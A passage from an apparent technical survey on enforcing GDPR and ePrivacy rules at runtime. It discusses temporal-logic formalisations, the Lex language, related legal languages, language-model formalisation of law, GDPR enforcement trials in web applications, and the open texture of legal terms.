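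The variables `act` and `controller` also had no quantifier. DAPRECO's convention is that such variables mean "for every act and every controller", but a reader may not know this, and other conventions exist. Under the definition of MFOTL that Degelo gives, a trace complies if the formula holds for at least one choice of values for the unquantified variables. One could then choose an identifier that never occurs in the trace, and the "if" part would always be false and the rule would never bind anyone. The researchers added the quantifier explicitly:

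```
ALWAYS FORALL act, controller.
  (EXISTS processing, processor, item, person, purpose, nomination.
     PersonalDataProcessing(processing, processor, item)
     AND isBasedOn(processing, act)
     AND (ONCE GiveConsent(act, person, processor, purpose))
     AND hasPurpose(processing, purpose)
     AND nominates(nomination, controller, processor)
     AND PersonalData(item, person))
  IMPLIES
  (EXISTS ability, proof.
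     AbleTo(ability, controller, proof)
     AND Demonstrate(proof, controller, act))
```

The formalization assumes that the software asks permission before it processes personal data, which makes `PersonalDataProcessing` suppressable, and that it reports everything else. WhyEnf accepted the formula as transparently enforceable. The enforcer blocks processing when the system cannot demonstrate the consent behind it, and otherwise does not intervene.

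Hublet and colleagues did the same for every provision of Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17 that DAPRECO covers. They report many problems with unclear events, inaccurate timing, unused variables and lack of clarity. Legal experts had validated a small part of DAPRECO, including the formula for Article 7(1), for accuracy, completeness, correctness, consistency and conciseness. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the experts missed the errors because they had no documented meanings for the events and because the notation's way of representing time was too complex even for them to use properly.

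Part of this criticism depends on how one reads DAPRECO. Its notation lacked a complete formal semantics, so the researchers had to reconstruct one from descriptions in earlier papers, and DAPRECO may have been intended to link consent and processing less tightly in time. But this ambiguity is itself a problem, because an enforcer cannot use a formula whose meaning readers have to guess.

### What the corrected formula still misses

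The 2024 case study involved no lawyers either, and its final formula has gaps that a lawyer might have caught. The "if" part requires that the person gave the consent in question. Suppose the ticket seller's agent claims to rely on a consent that Alice never gave. The trace contains no such consent, so the "if" part is false and the formula permits the processing, even though the company cannot demonstrate a consent that never existed. A separate formula for Article 6, which requires a legal basis, could catch this case, but the formula for Article 7(1) does not. Moving the consent clause to the "then" part would close the gap, and the enforcer could still guarantee the rule by blocking the processing.

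The formula also applies only where a controller has nominated a processor, which under the GDPR is a separate party that handles data on the controller's behalf. If the ticket seller sends its own email and reports no nomination, the formula imposes no duty, although Article 7(1) binds controllers whether or not they use a processor. The repaired consent event also wrongly records the processor, rather than the ticket seller, as the recipient of Alice's consent.

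Other parts of the formula describe lasting facts, such as `PersonalData(item, person)`, which means that an item relates to a person. MFOTL treats these like any other event, so they are true only at moments when the software reports them. If the software reports only once, when Alice opens her account, that her address is personal data, the predicate is no longer true when the next email is sent. This is the same error as the one over the timing of consent, but it is harder to notice. To avoid it, the software has to report the fact again with every use, or the formula needs another ONCE.

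These faults are hard to see in the formula, even though they are fairly easy to describe in English. Hublet and colleagues concluded that work with lawyers would need a more readable language than MFOTL. They also left open how to adapt a general formalisation of a law to a particular system.

### Definitions, duties and exceptions in Lex

Lex, a language from the same group at ETH Zurich, addresses both problems. Its main description, *Lex: A Tool-Supported Methodology for Compliance by Design* by Hublet, Merane and colleagues, was still a working draft when Degelo extended the language in a thesis of May 2025. A Lex text keeps the articles and paragraphs of the statute, and a compiler turns it into a single MFOTL formula. It has three basic types of rule:

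| Type of rule | Lex keyword | Example from marketing law |
|---|---|---|
| "X counts as Y" | `constitute` | An email counts as an automated communication |
| "If X, then Y must hold" | `oblige` | If someone sends automated marketing, the recipient must have consented |
| "If X, rule R does not apply" | `except` | If the recipient is an existing customer, the consent rule does not apply |

Legal theorists call the first type constitutive and the second regulative. Legalese's *Constitutive vs Regulative Rules*, a guide to L4, another legal programming language, explains that a constitutive rule "names no party, sets no deadline, and cannot be breached". For example, nobody can violate the rule that an email counts as an automated communication; it matters only because a duty uses that definition.

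Degelo's main example is Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive, which governs the ticket seller's newsletters. Its five paragraphs do different jobs:

- Paragraph 1 requires prior consent for direct marketing by automated calls, fax or email.
- Paragraph 2 makes an exception for a seller that obtained a customer's email address in the course of a sale. The seller may email that customer about its own similar products, as long as it offers a free and easy way to object, both when it collects the address and in each message.
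- Paragraph 3 tells member states to deal with other kinds of unsolicited marketing.
- Paragraph 4 prohibits disguising or concealing the sender's identity.
- Paragraph 5 limits paragraphs 1 and 3 to recipients who are natural persons, as opposed to companies.

Degelo formalises paragraphs 1, 2 and 5. Paragraph 3 is too general to yield a concrete rule, and Degelo leaves the honesty requirement of paragraph 4 to the system itself. That choice suits conventional software with fixed message templates better than an AI agent that writes its own messages, because the agent could misstate whom it writes for. In simplified form, with a consistent order of sender and recipient, the core of the formalisation is:

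```
rule "email communication"
  whenever    email(sender, recipient, purpose, category)
  constitute  automated(sender, recipient, purpose, category)

article "13"
paragraph "1"
  rule "consent requirement"
    whenever  automated(sender, recipient, "marketing", category)
    oblige    marketing_consent(recipient, sender)

paragraph "2"
  rule "existing customers"
    whenever  obtained_email(sender, recipient, category)
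              NOT objected(recipient, sender, category)
    except    article "13" paragraph "1"

paragraph "5"
  rule "natural persons"
    whenever  natural_person(recipient)
    scope     article "13" paragraph "1"
```

Two more `constitute` rules cover automated calls and faxes. A `scope` rule is the reverse of an exception, in that the paragraph applies only when the rule's condition holds.

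Suppose Alice never consented to marketing but bought concert tickets last spring and has not objected to emails about concerts. If the agent emails her about next season's concerts, the exception holds and the consent rule does not apply. If it emails her about hotel rooms, the exception fails because the company never obtained her address through a sale in that category, and the enforcer blocks the message. Somebody has to decide beforehand which products belong to the same category, and the word "similar" leaves that open to argument.

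To produce the MFOTL formula, the compiler adds "and no exception holds" to the condition of each rule that has exceptions:

```
ALWAYS FORALL sender, recipient, category.
  automated(sender, recipient, "marketing", category)
    AND NOT existing_customer_exception(sender, recipient, category)
    AND natural_person(recipient)
  IMPLIES marketing_consent(recipient, sender)
```

The compiler handles exceptions to exceptions in the same way. It requires that definitions and exceptions never depend on each other in a circle, because it could not put circular rules in order. If a legislature adds an exception, the programmer only adds a rule at the corresponding place in the text, whereas an engineer working directly in MFOTL would have to find every formula that the exception affects.

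The capability check also applies to definitions. An enforcer can suppress "automated communication" only if it can suppress every action the definition covers. If the ticket seller's software let the enforcer block emails but not automated calls, the whole consent rule would fail the check, and the company would learn of the problem before the system ran.

The check cannot detect legal mistakes, and Degelo's formalisation contains several. The exception for existing customers switches off the whole of paragraph 1, so it also permits automated sales calls and faxes to them, while the directive exempts only email. The exception also omits the condition that the seller must offer customers a chance to object. The events list sender and recipient in inconsistent orders. Because the compiled formula matches them by position, the `scope` rule tests whether the *sender* of an email is a natural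 person, and marketing by companies would escape the consent rule. The type checker cannot catch this, since sender and recipient both have the type "person". These mistakes don't affect the thesis's results about the language, but they show that a formalisation still needs careful legal review even when its notation is readable.

### Refining a general text for one system

A formalisation of Article 13 that many companies can share must use general terms, such as "marketing consent". An enforcer needs events that a particular program reports, such as a click on a particular button. Degelo connects the two through refinement, a standard method in software verification for deriving a concrete specification from an abstract one. The worked example adapts Article 13 to Pretix, an open-source ticketing system:

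| In the general text | In the refinement for Pretix |
|---|---|
| The recipient has given marketing consent | The user has given consent and has not withdrawn it since |
| Automated calls and faxes | Assumed never to occur |
| The recipient is a natural person | Assumed always true |
| The customer has objected to marketing of similar products | Assumed always true, so the exception never applies |
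| No age requirement | The recipient must also be over 18 |

Several of these choices are stricter than the law. The assumption that every customer has objected removes the exception for similar products, so the company need not argue about similarity and always has to obtain consent. The condition on age is an extra policy of the kind a company might adopt for its own reasons. (Because of the inconsistent order of arguments, the published version actually tests the sender's age.)

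Two theorems, which Degelo credits to Hublet and colleagues' draft paper, justify the method. If the general specification is enforceable, so is every valid refinement of it. Every trace that complies with the refinement also complies with the general text when its concrete events are translated back into general ones. A lawyer who has approved the general text therefore does not have to recheck its logic for each system.

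The compiler restricts the changes that a refinement can make. A refinement can replace a duty with a stricter one but not a weaker one. Whether it can widen or narrow a definition depends on where the defined term appears. "Automated communication" appears in the condition that triggers the duty, so a refinement may define it more widely, which brings more messages under the rule, but not more narrowly. Consent would appear in what the duty requires, so a refinement could define it more strictly but not more loosely. A refinement can add an exception only to replace an existing one.

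The theorems don't cover the assumptions. If someone later gives the ticket seller's agent a tool for making phone calls, the assumption that automated calls never occur becomes false. The general text would require consent for those calls, but the refined rule that the enforcer runs doesn't mention them. A company would therefore need to review the refinement each time it changes its agent's tools.

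Degelo imagines a library of formalised legal texts, in which one group formalises and audits the GDPR, a second refines that version for social media, and each provider refines it again. In May 2025, Lex did not yet support refinement in several steps.

### Duties that arise from a breach

Some legal duties begin only after someone has broken another rule. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, for example, a company that has processed personal data unlawfully must erase them. Logicians call such duties contrary-to-duty obligations, and they cause surprising trouble. Suppose that the ticket seller has also promised Alice to keep her purchase history, as long as it processes it lawfully:

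1. The company ought to process the data lawfully.
2. It ought to be the case that, if the company processes the data lawfully, it keeps them.
3. If the company has processed the data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
4. The company has processed the data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, something ought to be the case if it is true in every ideal situation. From 1 and 2 it follows that the company ought to keep the data, since in an ideal situation it processes them lawfully and keeps them. From 3 and 4 it follows that the company ought to erase them. These obligations contradict each other, yet no lawyer would find the case difficult, because the company broke the first rule and so must erase the data.

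More refined deontic logics avoid the contradiction by using conditional obligations. In these logics, "if unlawful, erase" means that, of the situations in which the company has processed the data unlawfully, the best are those in which it erases the data, regardless of what would have been best without the breach. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) encodes logics of this kind for automated theorem provers, and one of its two case studies concerns duties after a breach of the GDPR.

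MFOTL has no symbol for "ought". A duty is a condition that permitted traces satisfy, so the contradiction does not arise, but there is another difficulty. Suppose the ticket seller's policy combines "never process data unlawfully" with "erase any unlawfully processed data within a week". Once a trace contains unlawful processing, it violates the policy whatever happens next, so the policy does not distinguish a company that erases the data the next day from one that never does.

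If the enforcer can prevent every breach of the main rule, the follow-up duty never takes effect and does no harm. If it cannot, the combined policy is unenforceable. The practical solution is to split the policy. A monitor watches the rule that the enforcer cannot guarantee, and the enforcer receives the follow-up duty alone, with the breach as an ordinary observable event. The GDPR's duty to notify the authorities of a data breach is a good candidate:

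```
ALWAYS FORALL incident.
  breach_detected(incident) IMPLIES
    EVENTUALLY[0,72h] notify_authority(incident)
```

An enforcer can ensure that a notification goes out within 72 hours of the company detecting the theft of a customer database, if the software can send one, though it cannot undo the theft. The formula simplifies Article 33 of the GDPR, which exempts breaches unlikely to put anyone at risk and qualifies the deadline with "where feasible". A company would probably want the enforcer to alert a responsible employee well before the deadline and send a basic notice itself only if nobody acts.

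Languages designed for contracts let a rule state what happens when it is breached. In L4, according to Legalese's *regulative rules*, a rule specifies what a party must do, what follows if the party does it, and what follows if the party does not. A drafter can thus write "the seller must refund the ticket within 14 days, or else owes interest" as a single rule. If the seller misses the deadline, interest becomes due without violating the formula for the whole contract.

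### eFLINT, Catala and deontic logics compared with Lex

eFLINT makes more of the relationships between people than Lex does. van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *eFLINT*, base the language on the framework of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, in which a duty always has a counterpart: if one person has a duty, another has a claim that the first perform it. A person may also have a power, meaning the ability to change other people's duties and permissions. Alice's erasure request is an exercise of such a power, because it creates a duty for the ticket seller that did not exist before.

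An introductory eFLINT example concerns homework. A child has the power to ask a parent for help, and the request creates a duty for the parent. The duty's "violated when" condition becomes true when the homework is due, and the duty ends when the parent helps. In the test scenario, the parent helps only after the deadline. eFLINT classifies the trace as action-compliant because every action was permitted, but not as duty-compliant because the parent violated the duty. The two kinds of compliance are independent. An agent that erases Alice's data on time but emails her without permission would be duty-compliant but not action-compliant.

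After a violation, an eFLINT trace continues with the duty still open until someone performs it. The trace also contains enough information to determine when the violation occurred and who was responsible, which would help an operator explain itself to an authority. eFLINT does less to prevent violations. Degelo notes that developers have used it to check an actor's permission before an action, but also in systems that let some violations happen and then reacted.

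Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed the Catala language for a different part of the law, statutes that are "algorithms in disguise", such as tax rules. Like Lex, Catala follows the structure of the legal text and lets exceptions override general rules. They tried it on a section of the US federal income tax and on French family benefits, and in the process found a bug in the official French implementation. Catala was not designed for enforcement. A benefit calculation takes a family's circumstances and returns an amount, and it involves little sequence of events, so an enforcer has nothing to interrupt. Catala could still supply part of an enforceable rule. For example, a Catala program might compute the refund due to Alice, while an MFOTL formula requires the agent to pay that amount within 14 days.

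Deontic logics are most useful before the system runs. Benzmüller and colleagues translate them into higher-order logic, which is very expressive and has powerful theorem provers. A designer can then use a prover to check whether a set of rules contradicts itself or what it implies in a given case, and can replace the underlying logic if the answers look wrong. Benzmüller and colleagues also propose an architecture in which such a reasoner assesses an AI system's proposed actions before the system carries them out. Because higher-order logic is undecidable, the prover isn't guaranteed to reach an answer, let alone within milliseconds. Their case studies suggest that this seldom hinders experiments, but an enforcer that has to respond before an email goes out would need stronger assurance.

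| Language | Expresses best | Role in prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Lex | Definitions, duties with deadlines, and exceptions | Compiles to formulas with which an enforcer can block and cause actions |
| eFLINT | Powers, and duties that one person owes another | Can check permission before an action; has tolerated some violations and reacted to them |
| Catala | Calculations with many exceptions | None intended |
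| Deontic logics | Obligations and permissions, including those after a breach | Mainly tests the rules for contradictions and consequences |

Lex most closely fits the ticket seller's rules on consent and erasure, because it is the only one of these languages that both gives the enforcer a deadline to act on and checks that the enforcer can act on it. Lex is also the newest of them, and its published example is small.

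### Translating law with language models

*Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (2026) describes writing law by hand in formal languages such as eFLINT as labour-intensive and dependent on specialised training. Several projects therefore have language models write the formal rules. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a model translate statutes, regulations and precedents into an extension of Catala with operators for duties and time. It treats the translation as a random process, since a model may produce different programs from the same text. One plausible translation therefore gives an operator only weak evidence that it is correct, and differences between several attempts may indicate where the law is ambiguous.

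*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* tested the idea on the GDPR. Several AI agents with different roles drafted and revised the formalisations, automated checks tested them, and people validated a selection. The models did well on provisions with a clear trigger, such as a duty that begins when a customer makes a request. They failed on four other kinds of provision:

- **Absolute rights.** Alice's right to object to direct marketing is an example, because the company's own interests cannot outweigh it.
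- **Narrow exceptions.** The exception in Article 13 for a seller's existing customers has several conditions, all of which must hold.
- **Violations by omission.** A company that never informs its customers breaks the law without doing anything that appears in a log.
- **The difference between procedure and substance.** Having Alice's consent is a matter of substance, and being able to demonstrate it is a matter of procedure.

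Most of the failures came from how the models represented the law, while their logic was usually sound. People make the same kinds of mistake. Degelo's version of Article 13 makes a narrow exception too wide, and the corrected formula for Article 7(1) confuses substance with procedure by imposing the duty to demonstrate consent only where consent exists. Neither a type checker nor a theorem prover detects such errors, because the formulas are consistent and enforceable. A model can therefore save the pair much of the drafting, but the lawyer still has to judge the draft.

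That judgment is easier to make with concrete cases than with formulas. An eFLINT script describes a starting situation and a series of actions, then checks whether anyone has violated a duty. A lawyer can write down the right answers for a few dozen such cases without reading any logic, and the engineer can run them against every draft of the formula, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Two cases would have exposed the faults in how the formula treats existing customers under Article 13: an automated sales call to Alice, and a marketing email that gives her no way to object. The directive forbids both without her consent, but the formula permits them.

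## Connecting the enforcer to running software: the GDPR trials

An enforcer can act only on events that reach it. Ordinary software writes rows to a database, calls functions and sends messages, but it does not report that Alice gave consent or that the company used her address for marketing. Somebody has to write instrumentation, which is code that translates these actions into the events used in the formula and carries out the enforcer's commands. Researchers have tried this on GDPR rules since 2019, first with a recorded log and then with running web applications.

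### GDPR duties in a foundation's case log

Arfelt and colleagues first sorted the GDPR's 99 articles by whether a program could check them from a log. Many could not be checked this way because they address member states and supervisory authorities or concern how an organisation is set up, such as the duty to appoint a data-protection officer. Others regulate content. A program can check that the company sent Alice a privacy notice, but a human auditor has to judge whether the notice contains what the law requires.

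In the remaining duties, one observable action requires or forbids another. The researchers wrote formulas for parts of eight articles, covering lawful processing, withdrawal of consent, information at collection, access, erasure, restriction, objection, data minimisation and storage limitation. They could formalise the last two but not monitor them, because those formulas set no deadline.

Their test log, from the Danish grant-giving foundation, ran from December 2013 to June 2015 and recorded office steps such as "review" and "payout". To apply the formulas, they had to decide what each step meant in GDPR terms:

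| Log entry | GDPR action it stands for |
|---|---|
| Application received | The applicant consents to use of the application |
| Review | The foundation uses the application |
| Approve | The foundation gains a legal ground to use the applicant's account number |
| Payout | The foundation uses the account number |
| Retract application | The applicant requests deletion |
| Notify (rejected), or Complete | The foundation deletes the data |

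MonPoly then found 17 violations. Eight were the undeleted applications, and one was the payment without approval. In seven others, an account number was in the system before the foundation had approved the grant, and in the remaining one, someone recorded a payment after closing the case. The researchers count even this late entry as a true violation by the letter of the law.

The real number may be higher because the table's last row treats a rejection notice or a closed case as a deletion, though neither shows that anyone deleted anything. If the foundation had closed a case and kept the file, the monitor would have reported nothing. An enforcer cannot rely on this inference because it has to make the deletion happen.

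### The events and the seven violation patterns

For the trial in *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet and colleagues built the events into the software. Each value a person enters receives its own identifier, here called a tag, and nearly every event includes the tag of the data it concerns.

| Events | Triggered by | The enforcer can |
|---|---|---|
| Giving or withdrawing consent; requesting access, correction or erasure; restricting use or lifting the restriction; objecting | The person | Observe |
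| Collecting data, sharing them with another controller, claiming a legal ground | The application | Observe |
| Using data for a purpose | The application | Suppress |
| Granting access, correcting, erasing, notifying another controller of an erasure | The application | Cause |

The policy requires that none of seven patterns ever occurs:

| Provision | Violation | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and consent | The application uses data for a purpose without current consent or a claimed legal ground | Suppress the use |
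| Restriction | It uses data while the person's restriction is in force | Suppress the use |
| Objection | It uses data after claiming a legal ground to which the person then objected | Suppress the use |
| Access | It does not grant a request for access | Grant access |
| Rectification | It does not carry out a requested correction | Correct the data |
| Erasure | It does not carry out a requested erasure | Erase the data |
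| Erasure of shared data | It erases data without telling a controller that received them | Send the notification |

EnfPoly, the enforcer in this trial, predates WhyEnf and acts only when it receives a report. The researchers therefore wrote two versions of the erasure rule. One erases data as soon as the person asks, and the other waits for a chosen number of days, up to 30. They thought the immediate version was probably closer to the spirit of "without undue delay". It is also technically safer, because the delayed version cannot erase the data until the first report after the chosen period arrives.

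The formulas correct two faults in the 2019 versions. The earlier formulas did not check who had originally supplied the data, so one user's consent could justify using another user's data. They also let an application override an objection by claiming the same legal ground again.

The second correction goes too far. Under the new pattern, an objection blocks every later use of the item, for any purpose, even if the person afterwards consents. It also blocks use on any legal ground, while the GDPR's general right to object covers only processing based on public interest or legitimate interests. If the ticket seller claims its contract with Alice as the ground for using her email address and she objects, the enforcer will stop the company from sending her the tickets.

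Another fault makes the enforcer too lenient. The event for claiming a legal ground does not include a purpose. Once the company has claimed the contract as its ground for using Alice's address, that claim also counts as a ground for marketing under the first pattern, and the enforcer lets through a newsletter she never agreed to. Adding the purpose to both the claim and objection events would remove most of these problems.

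### How tags follow personal data

An application rarely uses personal data exactly as people entered them. It combines, sorts and summarises them, and the results may also be personal data. Hublet and colleagues therefore ran their applications in a special environment that keeps track of where each value came from. The ticket seller's website would work like this:

1. **Tagging at input.** Alice enters her email address and her favourite kind of music in a form. A browser extension gives each value a fresh tag and reports to the enforcer the purposes she has accepted for it. The environment reports the collection and waits for the enforcer's acknowledgement before the application may process the data.
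2. **Tracking through computation.** Developers write the application in a Python-like language that passes tags on automatically. If the program uses Alice's taste in music to choose three concerts for her, the resulting list carries the tag of that entry.
3. **Checking at output.** Developers label every output with a purpose. When the application tries to send Alice the list for marketing, the environment reports one use for each tag on the message. If she accepted marketing for her address but not for her taste in music, the enforcer suppresses the use and the environment withholds the whole message.

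Many earlier systems kept personal data in a protected store and checked each request to read it. Such a system can refuse to release Alice's music preferences, but once it releases them, it cannot control the list of concerts that the application derives from them.

The environment checks data only at outputs, although the GDPR's definition of processing includes collecting, storing and consulting them. The researchers argue that checking only outputs misses no violation that an enforcer could have prevented. In their view, data that never influence an output can hardly be necessary for the company's purpose, so holding them breaches data minimisation, which they consider beyond runtime enforcement. The company remains liable for the unlawful storage, so it would need another way to find personal data that its system holds but never uses.

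The method also depends on a programming language that passes on tags at every step. A language model does not do this, so an AI agent needs a different solution.

### Erasing and correcting derived data

Because derived values keep their tags, an erasure can reach them as well. When the enforcer orders the erasure of an item, the environment takes four steps:

1. It finds every table, row and field in the database that carries the item's tag.
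2. It deletes the tagged rows and table contents, and resets individual fields to a default value.
3. It calls a handler, a function that the developers can supply to put the application back into a consistent state.
4. It reports the erasure to the enforcer.

The microblogging application shows why handlers are needed. Erasing only the text of a message would leave an empty message on the page, so the handler deletes the whole message. If the application had passed data influenced by the text to another controller, the report in step 4 would trigger the last of the seven patterns, and the enforcer would order a notification.

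To handle corrections, the environment must distinguish original values from derived ones. If Alice corrects her date of birth, the environment can replace the old date directly. An age group that the program calculated from that date can't be replaced this way, so the environment resets it to a default, and a handler can then recalculate it.

Tags cause problems when a value depends on many people's data. The ticket seller's revenue for the season would carry a tag from every purchase, so erasing Alice's purchase would reset the total unless a handler recalculated it, even though a total over thousands of customers may not be personal data. Access requests raise a similar problem, because a value derived from both Alice's and Bob's data may reveal something about Bob. Hublet and colleagues chose the cautious solution, which is to omit from Alice's copy anything that Bob's consent does not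 cover.

### Code and delay in three applications

The researchers moved three existing applications into this environment and kept their original functions. Code written specifically for privacy made up less than 10% of each application:

| Application | Program code (lines) | Privacy code (lines) | Page templates (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblog | 140 | 16 | 100 |
| Conference management | 312 | 47 | 502 |
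| Health records | 142 | 25 | 852 |

The percentage is low partly because the total includes page templates, which mostly determine how pages look. Without them, privacy code makes up about 10 to 15%, which is still modest. Neither figure includes the work of moving an application into an unfamiliar language, which would be harder for a large commercial system than for programs of a few hundred lines.

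On a high-end laptop, ordinary requests such as posting a message or opening one patient's record took less than 75 milliseconds in total. This was up to ten times as long as without enforcement, but a user would hardly notice the difference. The environment spent 70 to 90% of its running time waiting for the enforcer's verdicts, and its own computation added at most 10 milliseconds. Pages that list every paper or every patient took longer with or without enforcement, and enforcement again slowed them by at most a factor of ten.

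### What the 66% coverage figure means

Hublet and colleagues used Enforcement Tracker, a website that lists GDPR fines, to make a rough estimate of their approach's maximum coverage of the GDPR. In May 2023, 66% of the violations recorded there involved at least one article that their implementation addresses.

An enforcer would have prevented far fewer than 66% of these violations. The figure includes every case that cites one of the articles, whatever the company did wrong. For example, a company might break Article 6 by relying on a legal ground that a court later rejects, and the enforcer only logs such grounds. The figure also includes cases citing articles for which the researchers claim only "a technical starting point", such as the one requiring records of processing. The website lists only cases that authorities pursued, so it provides little information about violations that nobody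 detected.

Three provisions outside the system's reach each appear in at least 5% of the cases:

| Provision | Share of recorded violations |
|---|---|
| Security of processing, Article 32 | 22% |
| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | 10% |
| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | 9% |

These shares add up to 41%, more than the 34% of cases not counted in the first figure, so some cases must cite several provisions. The 9% is also uncertain because Hublet and colleagues label storage limitation as Article 5(1)(f), which is actually the principle of integrity and confidentiality, and the number may belong to either provision. If it refers to storage limitation, later tools such as WhyEnf could handle part of it.

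### An independent test in 2025

In *Making Web Applications GDPR Compliant*, Kalinowski, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested the 2023 system against two others, RuleKeeper and Fontus. For each system, they built the same small blog, where users choose topics, read matching posts and may receive marketing email. With a legal expert, they drew up 16 requirements that software can meet, then checked whether each system claimed to support them, implemented them and enforced them in practice.

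The 2023 system covered the most requirements, but it fully enforced only five of the 16:

| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Enforced | Legal basis, handling of consent, transparency, rectification, data portability |
| Supported in part or only in the design | Special categories of data, access, erasure, restriction, objection |
| Not enforced | Purpose limitation, data minimisation, storage limitation, integrity and confidentiality |
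| Mostly missing | Information for the person (1 of 12 required items), records of processing (1 of 7) |

Some of these grades are strict. For example, Article 17 requires erasure both on request and when a person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains, but the system handled only the first case. Other grades reflect gaps between the published design and the program. The design includes a marker for special categories such as health data, but Kalinowski and colleagues found no use of it in the source code. They also found code for objections but no way for a user to make one.

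The result for purpose limitation matters most to the ticket seller. When a user accepted marketing in the browser extension, the extension applied that consent to every field of the form. A customer who wanted a newsletter would also have allowed marketing based on her date of birth and telephone number. Users could set purposes for single fields, but only through an undocumented menu. The enforcer could not detect the problem from the events it received, because the fault lay in how the software had collected the consent. The system's developers acknowledged this limitation.

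The slowest page, which showed a user's chosen topics, took about six times as long with enforcement as without it. This agrees with the factor of ten that the developers had reported. The system crashed when several people used it at once, because their requests interfered with one another. The developers confirmed the problem but did not fix it in time for the test. All three systems needed help from their developers before they would run, and Kalinowski and colleagues concluded that none was ready for deployment.

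RuleKeeper met fewer requirements than the other two systems but handled developers' omissions more safely. It blocks any processing that developers have not declared in advance. In the other systems, developers have to mark the relevant data or add checks themselves, and an omission can let unlawful processing through. Blocking by default annoys developers because parts of their application stop working, but it also alerts them to missing declarations.

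### Instrumenting ordinary web applications

An omission of this kind can defeat even a sound enforcer. In 2022 an attacker stole the personal data of roughly a third of Australia's population from the telecommunications company Optus. Optus had an access-control mechanism, but because of a coding error, an old interface never called it. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet and colleagues use this case to argue that developers need to audit the instrumentation as well as the enforcer.

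InstrLib is a library that connects ordinary Python applications to EnfGuard. Developers mark the database fields that hold personal data and the functions that serve a purpose such as marketing, but they do not have to rewrite the application in a special language. InstrLib reports a use whenever a marked function reads or writes a marked field. It does not tag values, so it cannot follow personal data into an unmarked field.

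In one trial, the enforcer applied two rules to a microblog with 435 lines of code. The first prohibited marketing without current consent, and the second required a user's data to be deleted within one minute of the user asking. The instrumentation took about 90 lines and added less than 15 milliseconds to each request. When the enforcer suppressed a use of data, the function received an empty value instead.

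Some reporting errors are more serious than others. If the software reports a use that never took place, the enforcer may block something lawful, but no violation results. If the software fails to report a real use, the enforcer cannot check it. A missing report of consent, however, leads only to needless blocking, while a false one permits unlawful marketing. Hublet and colleagues turned these distinctions into a checklist for auditors, who must confirm for these two rules that the software never omits a use, a withdrawal or a deletion request, and never reports a consent or a deletion that did not happen.

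They worked through the checklist for the microblog and found the instrumentation correct, but the code in their appendix appears to fail the checklist twice. It reports a click on "yes" in the consent banner but has no instruction for reporting a withdrawal, so the enforcer would treat consent as permanent. The function that is supposed to delete all of a user's data removes the posts and the links to followers but leaves the account record, including the name and email address. They appear to have missed these simple mistakes in a very small program even though they were looking for mistakes of this kind.

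Degelo used InstrLib on a much larger application, the ticketing system Pretix, to enforce the refined version of Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive. Pretix had no record of marketing consent, so Degelo added fields for it and pages where customers could give or withdraw it. Pretix stores email addresses with both orders and customer accounts, and Degelo instrumented both so that the enforcer could block access to the addresses. Degelo gave the function that sends email the label "marketing". If Pretix also uses that function for order confirmations, a customer who refuses marketing may not receive those either.

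The main difficulty in testing was instrumenting too much of the program. Every access to an instrumented part has to wait for the enforcer, so the delays became very long where the program used such a part often. Degelo added a cache that stores recent results for a set time so that InstrLib need not repeat work. The cache may also delay the effect of a change, such as a withdrawal of consent that arrives before the stored result expires. The thesis gives no measurements for Pretix and leaves open how to determine which parts of a program can safely go unreported. For the ticket seller's marketing rule, reporting each change of consent and each attempt to send an email would be enough, provided that every email passes through the same function.

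## Whether provisions with open-textured terms can be enforced at all

Suppose that every email does pass through one instrumented function, and that the ticket seller now relies on the exception for emailing existing customers about similar products. The agent is about to offer Alice, who bought two concert tickets, a weekend at the opera with a hotel room included. The software can report the message's recipient, product and purpose, but these facts don't determine whether an opera weekend is "similar" to a concert ticket. Competent lawyers could disagree about that, but the enforcer still has to either release the email or block it.

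### Open texture in language and in law

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945, while arguing against the view that a statement is meaningful only if observation could conclusively verify it. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a predicate P as open-textured if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the facts determine whether P applies to *a*. One of Waismann's examples is an apparent cat that later becomes gigantic. English speakers have never decided whether such a creature would be a cat, because they have never needed to.

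Real cases of open texture often arise when something that speakers took for granted stops being true. Shapiro and Roberts take the example of "mother" from a dictionary entry by Simon Blackburn. The woman who produced the egg used to be the woman who carried the child, so nobody had to decide which of the two roles made her the mother. Once medicine separated the roles, established usage didn't settle the question. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 may contain a similar gap. Its consent rule covers "electronic mail", and its drafters are unlikely to have considered an AI agent that answers a question in a web chat and adds an offer at the end.

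The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought the idea of open texture into law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but its application to bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car is unclear. Hart argues that better drafting cannot remove all such doubts, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. If they did not foresee the toy car, they have not decided whether some quiet in the park should give way to the children's pleasure, so whoever decides the case makes that choice for the first time.

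Scholars disagree about whether Waismann and Hart described the same thing. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that they did not, and that Hart's version is closer to what lawyers generally call vagueness. The difference matters for enforcement. In Waismann's sense, most words for observable things are open, since a bizarre case could always arise in which it is unclear whether the word applies. Hart's examples include everyday cases, such as a bicycle in a park.

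Several other properties also make legal terms hard to apply:

| Property | Source of the doubt | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Open texture | A case that existing usage does not settle | Whether "electronic mail" includes an offer in an AI agent's chat reply |
| Vagueness | A scale with no cut-off point | "Large scale" monitoring of people, which obliges a company to appoint a data-protection officer |
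| Ambiguity | Two or more distinct readings | "One month" from 31 January, which could end in February or in March |
| Evaluative standard | A need to weigh competing interests | Whether a company's "legitimate interests" outweigh those of its customer |
| Deliberate delegation | A lawmaker's decision to let somebody else decide | "Reasonable care" in negligence, which courts define case by case |

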